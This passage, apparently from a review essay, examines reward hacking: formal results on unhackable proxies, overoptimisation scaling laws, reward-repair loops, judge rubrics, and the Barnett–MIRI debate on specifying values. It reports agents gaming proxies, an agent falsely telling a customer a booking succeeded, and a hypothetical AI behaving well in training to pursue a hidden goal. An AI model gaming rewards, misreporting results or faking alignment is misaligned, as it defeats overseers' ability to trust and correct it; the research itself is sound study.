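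The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The owner's average return is 1.5, and the average proxy return is 0.5. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy return doubles to 1, but the owner's return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When an agent may choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or belong to a trivial pair, in which one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof is short for agents that can pick a whole plan at random at the start:

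1. Suppose a non-trivial pair is unhackable. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. An agent that chooses between them at random can achieve any return in between by adjusting the probability.
2. Any other policy therefore has the same proxy return as one such mixture, and the same true return as another.
3. If those mixtures use different probabilities, a mixture halfway between them does better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. That would make the pair hackable.
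4. The probabilities must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

The argument works because expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so mixing policies mixes their returns in proportion. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that choose afresh at every step, and show that it still holds among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

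A correct potential function passes this test relative to the task reward because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. To pass it relative to the intended objective, a language-model reward would have to rank all policies as the designer would. No realistic prior can do that, so none can make a reward strictly ungameable.

The standard is very demanding, though. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or no agent would ever find them. The definition also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely to arise by accident. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also prove that any finite set of distinct policies has non-trivial unhackable proxies. In practice, the risk therefore depends on how large a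 reward's errors are and which policies an agent can reach.

### When more search helps and when it backfires

A simple selection problem shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose the true values of 100 candidate answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge's score for each answer is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the designer keeps the answer with the highest score. On average, the true value of that answer is about

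- 2.5 if the judge makes no errors
- 2.2 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5
- 1.8 if they have a standard deviation of 1.0

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind these figures. When the averages are zero, the expected true value is the score multiplied by

variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

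In the last case the variances are equal, so only half of the winning score, which averages about 3.5, reflects true value.

Errors like these waste part of the search, but further search never does harm, and stronger optimisation can make up for a poor judge. If the noisiest of these judges picks from 10,000 candidates, the winner's true value averages 2.7, which is higher than a perfect judge achieves with 100 candidates.

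Rare, large errors have a very different effect. Suppose the judge scores every answer exactly, except for a few answers of average quality that it mistakenly scores as 10. The table shows the average true value of the winning answer.

| Candidates | Exact judge | 1 answer in 1,000 fools the judge | 1 answer in 10,000 fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
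| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

More search helps at first and then does harm, because a large enough pool of answers almost certainly contains one that the judge wrongly scores highly. Making such answers ten times rarer allows about ten times as much search before the decline begins. In this example, the optimists are right if and only if these answers become rarer faster than search grows.

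#### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) precisely defines the distinction between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

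Under some technical conditions, if the error in the score is light-tailed and independent of the true value, stricter selection can raise the true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the true value of the highest-scoring answers falls back to the average for unselected answers, because an extreme score almost always comes from an ordinary answer with a very large error.

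Developers often try to limit gaming by penalising a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes its own outputs than the old policy did. Heavy tails can defeat this precaution. Suppose the starting model's chance of producing an output with a reward above t is 1/t³:

- For rewards above 1,000, the starting chance is one in a billion. Raising it to one in 100 adds about 10 or more to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15.
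- For rewards above a million, raising the chance to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

The average reward can therefore become very high while the model hardly seems to have changed.

#### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors aren't enough on their own. In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers. This is because a mediocre answer can score 6 with an error of about three standard deviations, which is much more common than an answer whose true value is six standard deviations above average.

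A judge's errors can also directly favour worse answers. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a judge may learn to reward length itself if longer answers are better throughout the training data. Optimisation then keeps making answers longer well after the extra length has begun to make them worse.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They suspect that errors related to quality explain most of the declines other researchers have observed. But the models were small, and the researchers couldn't search the whole space of possible outputs for extreme scores.

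### Early experiments with stronger optimisation

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied how gaming relates to an optimiser's power, using proxies they wrote by hand for several simulated environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to gaming in five of nine settings. In some of these failures, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then abruptly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. A designer who tested such a reward on a weak agent would have seen the true reward rise and missed the collapse.

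Gao and colleagues measured a more gradual decline in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

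For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α sets how much early optimisation helps, and β sets how quickly the harm grows. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β would double both the useful distance and the best achievable score. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which is good evidence for the optimists. Adding training data helped as well.

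Gao and colleagues compared language-model agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that a larger agent automatically exploits a judge more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold in more capable systems.

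Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so this evidence also favours larger models.

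### How much optimisation a better judge allows

A proxy can be accurate about familiar behaviour and still fail under optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

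In one traffic simulation, the true objective was short commutes and the proxy was average speed. In normal driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But an agent controlling a few autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps with them, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars waiting to merge were stuck indefinitely.

The researchers found the same breakdown in four other environments. In the table, higher numbers are better, and each environment has its own units.

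| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, best limit | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The limits penalise an agent for departing from the base policy. With a well-chosen limit, optimising a flawed proxy improved the true reward in every environment, though only slightly for the chatbot. But the table reports the setting with the highest true reward for each environment, and a designer who can't measure the true reward may choose a worse one. The table has no figure for training the chatbot on its "true" reward, which came from a larger reward model, because the researchers found that enough optimisation could game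 that model too.

They also derive a guarantee that connects accuracy with optimisation. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent has moved towards situations that the base policy rarely visits. If the agent spends all its time in situations that make up 1% of the base policy's experience, in the same proportions, χ² is 99. The formula then guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 4.3 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9, or 1.4 when it is 0.99.

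A better judge therefore supports more optimisation, as the optimists expect. But r describes only behaviour that the base policy already shows. A proxy can be badly wrong about other behaviour without lowering r, and the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that learns such behaviour. High accuracy on a fixed test set has the same weakness.

#### Slow returns from more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the best achievable true reward depends on the number of comparisons used to train a proxy. Their theory predicts that it grows roughly as

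√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more true improvement and risks gaming.

A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward, and the proxy reward models had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The predicted curve fitted the peak true reward well, although for the smallest proxy they couldn't distinguish it statistically from log M. Under the theoretical formula, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

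These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to stay ahead of stronger optimisation by collecting more preferences. They are weaker evidence about the value of a language-model prior. The theory treats the values of different answers as unrelated, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but a prior is useful because it carries knowledge from one case to another. The real proxies could generalise in this way and still followed the curve, but the main experiments varied the amount of preference data, not the knowledge a model had before it saw that data. Aouad and colleagues also used a single fixed language model to write the answers and didn't train it by reinforcement learning.

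### Weights, selection and prompts

The method of optimisation also affects which errors a system reaches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. The comparison is a calculation with five possible outputs, so it can show what is possible but not what usually happens in real models.

The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. In one version, the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs:

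- The stand-in for weight training improves the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as optimisation continues.
- Selection reaches 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.
- The stand-in for prompt rewriting, which can change behaviour only in a limited way, finishes at 0.60.

Restricting the optimiser looks like a good defence here, but it fails in another version, where the judge overrates a worthless output that the starting policy already produces half the time. The restricted method falls to 0.04 because it can exploit the error without moving far from the starting policy. The other two methods also do worse than the starting policy.

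Wahi concludes that no optimisation method is safest for every judge. A more powerful method can find more of the judge's errors, but it may also find better behaviour, and even a weak method is dangerous when an error is easy to find. The same applies to agents in games. The NetHack agent needed considerable skill to reach the hallucinated oracle, while a simple agent could learn to walk in circles on DoorKey.

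### An experiment that could decide the matter

Most of the available results vary either the accuracy of the reward model or the strength of the optimisation, or change both together. For example, Baumli and colleagues' agents earned more true reward with larger vision-language models, but part of the effect of larger Llama 2 models may have been to make cheating at NetHack more reliable. Neither comparison shows what happens when a more accurate reward model is paired with a stronger agent.

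A decisive experiment would pair each of several reward models of increasing size with several agents of increasing strength, keeping the task, prompts and training data the same. Gao and colleagues came fairly close by comparing two agent sizes under a small proxy reward model and again under a much larger one. But the larger agent was only five times the size of the smaller, and the true reward was itself a language model's score.

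The true reward should come from a source outside both models, such as a program that checks the state of a simulated world or people who inspect the finished work. Otherwise the experiment could miss any mistake that the judge shares with the model used to check it. The researchers would also need to separate the effect of an agent's ability from that of the amount of search, because a small model with 100,000 attempts may find errors that a large one with 100 attempts does not.

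Training should continue well beyond the first signs of success, with regular measurements of the true reward. If the final true reward keeps rising as judge and agent grow together, the optimists are right for that range of models. The critics are right if it falls, or if the true reward starts to decline earlier in training with each larger pair. The agents' ability levels would need to be closely spaced, since the abrupt collapses of 2022 suggest that a reward can look safe at one level and fail at the next.

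## Whether flawed language-model rewards can be caught and repaired

Designers can train an agent briefly on a flawed reward, see what goes wrong and rewrite the reward. The flaw that made the DoorKey agent walk in circles, for example, was easy to spot and fix. If most flaws are like this, it matters much less that language models introduce new ones.

A trial run reveals a flaw in the reward only if the run lasts long enough for the flaw to appear and the designer can tell success from failure without relying on that reward. Most of the evidence on repairs comes from simulated tasks in which the software reports success automatically.

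### Eureka and its fitness function

The best-known early system for repairing rewards is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, in a repeating loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the relevant parts of the simulator's code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A separate agent trains on each program that runs.
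3. A fitness function written by people scores how well each trained agent does the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a record of how the fitness score and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The record helps because a fitness score alone doesn't show which part of a reward is causing the problem. The researchers ran five rounds of this loop and repeated the search five times, producing 400 reward programs per task.

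Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. The comparison favoured Eureka by setting the winner of a large search against a single human-written reward, although the training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards. Eureka used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the design of its search is still instructive.

Eureka started with a definition of success for each task. For 20 of the tasks, which involved a pair of robot hands, the benchmark supplied a yes-or-no test of success that served as the fitness function. Eureka searched for a reward that was easier to learn from than this test, and shaping serves the same purpose on DoorKey.

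If the designers of the Lego task had used the height of the red block's bottom face as the fitness function, Eureka would have favoured reward programs that taught the robot to flip the block. Eureka therefore moves part of the specification problem from the reward to the fitness function.

Using a fitness function is still useful because it doesn't have to guide an agent through early learning. It can simply test the finished result, such as whether the red block is resting on the blue one, which is easier to write correctly than a reward for every step. However, keeping the best of hundreds of programs puts optimisation pressure on the fitness function too, so any mistake in it matters more as the search grows.

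Ma and colleagues also showed that people could steer the search with written comments. In that case, the person's judgment provides the trusted measure.

### Diagnosing a reward from a short run

Wang, Tang and colleagues tried a loop with far fewer language-model calls on their MiniGrid tasks, at most four for each reward design, apart from retries when the code fails. After Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the success rate is still below a target, Haiku receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a new version, up to three times. A fresh agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. The trial runs add at most 1,500 episodes, half the length of the final run.

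The system warns of possible gaming when the average shaped reward (the total the agent receives, including any bonuses) is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2. The agent that walked in circles met both conditions, with a success rate of about 5%. The system also warns that the bonuses may be too weak when both numbers are below 0.1.

The gaming rule is crude. An agent that farmed a small bonus in most trial episodes but succeeded in a quarter of them would not trigger the warning, because its success rate would be too high.

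Refinement raised success on the 8×8 DoorKey task from 58.3% to 97.6%, and on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 86.7%. It helped less on two tasks where the original language-model reward had made agents worse. Success rose from 38.2% to 54.4% on LavaGap and from 19.9% to 23.3% on FourRooms, but agents with no added reward reached 64.4% and 27.2%. Deleting the reward would have worked better on both tasks than rewriting it, but the refinement loop doesn't include that option.

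### What produced the gains

The researchers also ran several controls to find out which part of the method was responsible. Each figure is the average success rate, over about ten runs:

| Method | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with metrics only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with metrics and a fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
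| Revision with metrics, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

When Haiku received only the numbers and a request for an improvement, the resulting agents did no better on KeyCorridor than agents with no added reward, which succeeded 11.7% of the time.

Adding a list of common failure types to the prompt closed much of the gap. The list was the same for every reward, so it didn't depend on diagnosing the particular flaw. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what people already knew about how rewards fail.

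The specific warnings may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. The full method beat the fixed list by 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, and either difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of the DoorKey difference comes from one agent in the fixed-list group that succeeded only 1% of the time, while the other nine averaged about 97%.

#### The gaming detector and noisy reruns

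In a smaller test with three random seeds, removing the gaming detector raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and barely changed it on DoorKey. The researchers suspect that false alarms had led Haiku to spoil good rewards. This is plausible, because an agent that has only partly learned the task may collect bonuses for the key and the door but rarely finish, and the detector can't distinguish this from gaming.

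However, another result from the same test suggests that the improvement could be noise. Removing a detector for stalled learning lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, although that detector needs more than 1,000 trial episodes and could not have triggered in a 500-episode run. If removing an inactive part can change the result by 53 points, a 29-point change is weak evidence of the gaming detector's effect.

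The same noise makes the main KeyCorridor result less certain. In five smaller reruns of the standard method, average success ranged from 35% to 71% and was about 50% overall. Agents given one-attempt rewards reached 54.8% when they trained for as many episodes as the full method uses, so luck and longer training could explain much of refinement's apparent benefit on this task. The DoorKey result is much more reliable, because reruns averaged between 93% and 100%, while agents given a one-attempt reward reached only 57.9% even with longer training.

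#### The same prompt for everyone

The comparison between a single attempt and refinement was also uneven because the refinement prompts contained advice that the single-attempt prompt lacked. Wang, Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the complete prompt, which includes an explanation of the interface and warnings about common failures. Each pair of runs started from the same reward function.

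| Model and task | One attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, but this doesn't show that refinement is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and the other six didn't change. The researchers' test calculates how likely such a result would be if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Four gains out of four give a p-value of 0.125 even before correction, so the result could not have been significant however large the gains were.

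The table does suggest that rewards need less repair when the prompt is good and the model is strong. On DoorKey, for example, repair could barely improve DeepSeek V4 Pro's results.

A simple search may work as well as diagnosis. In another comparison, Haiku wrote two rewards, the system kept the one with the better trial results, and Haiku then wrote two revisions without warnings. This method used the same number of calls and training episodes as refinement and reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both figures are higher than Haiku's refinement results in the table, though again the differences could be due to chance. Like Eureka, this method needs an accurate measure of success to choose between rewards.

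### A false alarm in every round

HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running tasks, show what can happen without that measure. They reward a robot continuously for moving forward and have no point of completion, so the software reported a success rate of zero throughout, while the average reward was around 2,000. The system warned of gaming in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

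On Hopper, agents trained with these refined rewards reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes.

The researchers then replaced the success-based rules with warnings triggered when returns fell or stopped rising. This ended the false alarms but did not clearly improve on a single attempt. These warnings would also be a poor way to detect gaming, since an agent's return rises as it learns to walk in circles.

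### When an early trial picks the wrong reward

Even an accurate measure of success can mislead if the trial is too short. In the rubric-training study, self-praise became a problem only after hundreds of training steps. A short trial may also make a reward look useless when it would help later, because the agent can't yet do anything.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate rewards by pausing training, making several copies of the agent, and training each copy briefly on a different reward. It then scores all the copies on the same measure of success. Because the copies start from the same agent, differences in earlier training can't affect the comparison. RHYVE repeats the trial and treats the ranking as reliable only if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time by a clear margin.

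They tested this on FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task, with three hand-written rewards. They paused training at four points and tried four trial lengths at each. None of the rankings was reliable at the earliest point, but some were reliable at the next two. This supports the idea that an agent needs some skill before it can be used to compare rewards.

But reliability didn't steadily improve from there, since none of the rankings at the latest point met the standard either. At one point, one reward reliably ranked first in two shorter trials, while another reliably ranked first in the longest trial. Repeating a short trial can show that its result is consistent, but not that the winning reward will still be best after much more training.

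Because of the check, Wu and colleagues started training with a reward that is easy to learn from and later switched to one closer to the real task. The average peak success score was 0.389, compared with 0.215 when they used the second reward throughout. With eight runs per method and large differences between runs, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). When the single-reward method was given as much extra training as the checks had used, its peak rose to 0.339. However, switching rewards helped agents keep what they had learned. Their final score was 0.163, compared with 0.019 for the single-reward method with extra training.

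The same switch raised the peak from 0.145 to 0.207 with one set of rewards written by language models and from 0.211 to 0.639 with another. On a separate block-stacking task, no agent succeeded often enough for the check to rank the rewards.

### Making a judge harder to fool

When a model judges an agent's behaviour directly, the designer has no reward code to rewrite but can change the model's instructions or require it to be more confident.

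#### Rubrics fitted to true outcomes

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, worked with agents that handle customer requests such as changing an airline booking. The test environment checks the final state of the database, so the researchers knew whether each agent had succeeded. They first had a language model judge 85 labelled episodes using a generic rubric. The model then read examples the judge had got wrong, with their true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes on a separate set of episodes.

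In one test episode, the booking system rejected a payment because the amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this episode when using the generic rubric and failed it when using the fitted one.

Over the whole test set, false passes fell from 9 to 6 out of 52 failures, a reduction of a third, although the researchers describe it as roughly half. The difference is only three episodes, and the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant. On a shopping task, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

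The fitted rubric would still make a poor reward. The judge passed eight of the customer-service episodes, but only two were real successes, so an agent trained on its verdicts would receive three undeserved rewards for every deserved one. The judge had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do better. Quinn and colleagues tested the rubric only on recorded episodes, so the result doesn't show whether the rubric would stay as accurate once an agent was trained to satisfy it.

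#### A confidence threshold

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to decide whether a robot arm had completed tasks such as stacking blocks and erasing marks from a whiteboard. When they asked for a plain yes or no, the model answered yes too often. On 40 episodes that people had labelled, it marked 8 of the 18 failures as successes.

The researchers instead counted an episode as a success only if the model assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that false positives fell substantially. This repair takes very little extra work, but a stricter threshold can also reject real successes, and it doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong.

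The judge was good enough to be useful in this system. A second model generated videos of the robot at work, the judge picked out the successes, and the robot's policy trained on these along with successful real episodes. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of real attempts, up from 46.0%. Training on successful real episodes alone resulted in a 75.2% success rate.

Human labels contributed to this result, because Guo and colleagues had found the original judge too inaccurate and trained it further on real episodes labelled as successes or failures. Two rounds of copying successful behaviour also give an agent much less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than a long search for whatever the judge will accept.

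### How much ground truth a repair needs

All of these repairs compare the reward with another source of truth. Eureka uses the fitness function, while the DoorKey warnings and the FrankaCabinet trials use a success measure built into the simulator. The rubric depends on database records, and without them Quinn and colleagues' method returns the generic rubric it started with.

Defenders of language-model rewards can reply that a few ground-truth labels may be enough to reveal a flawed reward. Guo and colleagues exposed an obvious problem with 40 labels, and labelling 40 episodes is far easier than writing a good reward.

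<br>

This works for common errors but not for rare ones. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures. A sample of 18 failures has only about a 17% chance of including a mistake. A designer would need to check about 300 failures and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Yet in the earlier example of an agent that succeeds once in a thousand episodes, a 1% error rate made about nine in ten rewards undeserved.

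A better approach is to check the episodes that the judge has passed. In the same example, a person who checked ten of them would expect to find about nine mistakes. Checking would have to continue throughout training, because the agent's behaviour changes and new errors can appear. This still takes fairly little work, and it should catch many flaws wherever a person can recognise success by looking.

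The success check used to judge a reward can also be wrong. In NetHack, the check counted a hallucinated oracle as a success, so a search like Eureka's would have favoured a reward that taught the agent to cheat. The DoorKey warning would have missed the problem too, because the agent "succeeded" about 30% of the time. The researchers had to watch the agents to see that a reworded prompt worked better.

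Repairs are therefore most dependable on tasks like DoorKey, where a program can already recognise success and a language-model reward mainly saves training time. The case for these rewards is strongest where nobody can write such a program, for example to judge a negotiator's style or detect everything that might go wrong in a kitchen. To repair the reward in those cases, designers have to rely on people's judgment of the agent's behaviour, and they cannot correct errors that those people also miss.

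## Whether understanding an intention is enough to specify it

Repairing a reward requires a way to tell good behaviour from bad without relying on that reward. A language model that could do this about as well as a person, in any situation, would provide the check that is missing for kitchens and negotiations. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 was close to having this ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed with the conclusions he drew from this.

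Much of the dispute turns on three things a system might do with an objective. In the Lego example:

- A system *knows* the objective if it can predict that people want the red block resting on the blue one.
- It *states* the objective if, when asked about any outcome, it gives a score that matches what people want.
- It *pursues* the objective if it acts to get the blocks stacked.

### The wish and the burning building

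Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine, and the user gives each possible outcome a probability of resetting time. Time keeps restarting until an outcome survives, so

final probability ∝ original probability × (1 − reset probability)

If a fair coin toss has a 99% chance of being reset when it lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds are 99 to 1 that the final result is tails.

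The narrator, who uses a wheelchair, wants to get their mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the narrator identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button and makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. A falling beam kills the narrator before they can reach the button.

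Distance from the building is a proxy, like the height of the Lego block, and patching it doesn't help much. If the narrator rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. A person would also care about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and nobody can predict which of these the pump will put at risk. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

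The pump perfectly pursues whatever function it receives, so the disaster comes entirely from how the narrator stated the wish. The pump understands nothing, so the story doesn't address whether a machine could understand the wish. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who cited the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay is about how complex those values are, which matters because designers would have to make a superintelligence pursue them.

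Other writers did use the story to make a point about understanding. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, pairs it with the claim that a mind that didn't evolve with us would lack our common sense and wouldn't know to leave squid out of a cake. Current language models clearly know this, so that version of the argument is less convincing now.

One reader objected that the pump would probably just send a firefighter, since rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people clear. The answer depends on how hard the pump pushes. Suppose the original chance of a rescue is 1 in 10, the chance of such an explosion is 1 in a million, and the explosion never causes a reset:

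- If a rescue has a reset probability of 99%, it is still about 1,000 times likelier than the explosion.
- If a rescue has a reset probability of 99.999999%, the explosion is about 1,000 times likelier.

The wish has the same flaw in both cases, but it does little harm until the pump strongly favours extreme distances.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett claims that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to write an explicit function that judges outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. He calls this the value identification problem. He says repeatedly that he isn't accusing them of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values, which is a separate problem. He also accepts that an AI might understand those values without acting on them.

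As evidence, he cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values are too complex for anyone to write down by hand as a function.
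2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and it usually does what users mean when their literal words would allow something else.
3. People can ask it about an outcome and read the answer, so they can use its knowledge as a function.
4. An adequate statement of human values is therefore within reach, and this part of the problem is easier than MIRI's writing suggested.

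The third step goes beyond the claim that GPT-4 understands people. A system that understood human values but lied about them, or refused to answer, would be useless as a source of reward. Barnett uses "adequate" to mean about as good as human judgment. He expected that models that handle both images and text would soon fix nearly all of GPT-4's remaining errors.

One participant in the discussion reduced the argument to a very short program that calls GPT and asks what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. About a year later he still stood by the argument, but said his careless wording had made it easy to misread. In another restatement, he said that whether human values had turned out to be simple mattered less than having a representation of them that developers can use during training.

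#### What MIRI had expected

Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for ten years, denied that MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett replied with a passage he attributes to Yudkowsky, which says that a certain function would probably solve the whole problem of value identification for a superintelligence.

The passage supports Barnett's claim that MIRI cared about explicit functions. But the function it describes takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. No ordinary person could make that evaluation, so a model that matches ordinary judgment would still fall well short of the function described.

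### Knowing what people want without pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences. He says he always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting what people would approve of, so he considers GPT-4's success progress on the easy part of the problem. He compares it to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but is impossible to build for other reasons. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because designers have more to get into the AI's preferences, using methods that are already unreliable.

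Bensinger explained why training might correct an AI's beliefs but leave its goals wrong. An AI with false beliefs makes mistakes that training corrects. But suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its trainers will help it do so later. It behaves just as well in training as an AI that shares the trainers' goals, so training does not favour either one.

Another participant answered that developers choose what training rewards and can penalise bad behaviour as easily as false predictions. The feedback can also become more detailed as the AI improves. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie can then learn the rare exceptions. This is a good reply for any bad goal that shows up as bad behaviour in training, but it doesn't address Bensinger's example, in which the behaviour is the same.

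The short program has a related problem. A capable model makes human values easier to describe briefly, but it does the same for other goals. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chance of emerging. If, to use invented numbers, "what people value" takes 20 bits and "what people rate highly" takes 12, training is 2⁸ = 256 times as likely to produce an AI that seeks high ratings as one that seeks what people value. A better model might cut these to 12 bits and 4, but the ratio would still be 256. Nobody knows whether the goal of high ratings is in fact simpler.

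Barnett mostly grants this objection. He says he was discussing one part of the problem and never claimed the whole was easy. He is unsure how hard it is to make an AI pursue a given function, and thinks there is little strong evidence either way. Some participants went further and asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't in some sense have them.

A more recent version of the pessimistic argument is that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by analogy with natural selection, which selected people for reproduction without making it their goal. Critics point out that natural selection worked on creatures that mostly had no concept of genetic fitness, while a model trained on human text already has human-like concepts from which its preferences could form.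 This makes a good outcome more plausible, but having the right concept available doesn't mean that training will select it.

### Outcomes an optimiser would seek out

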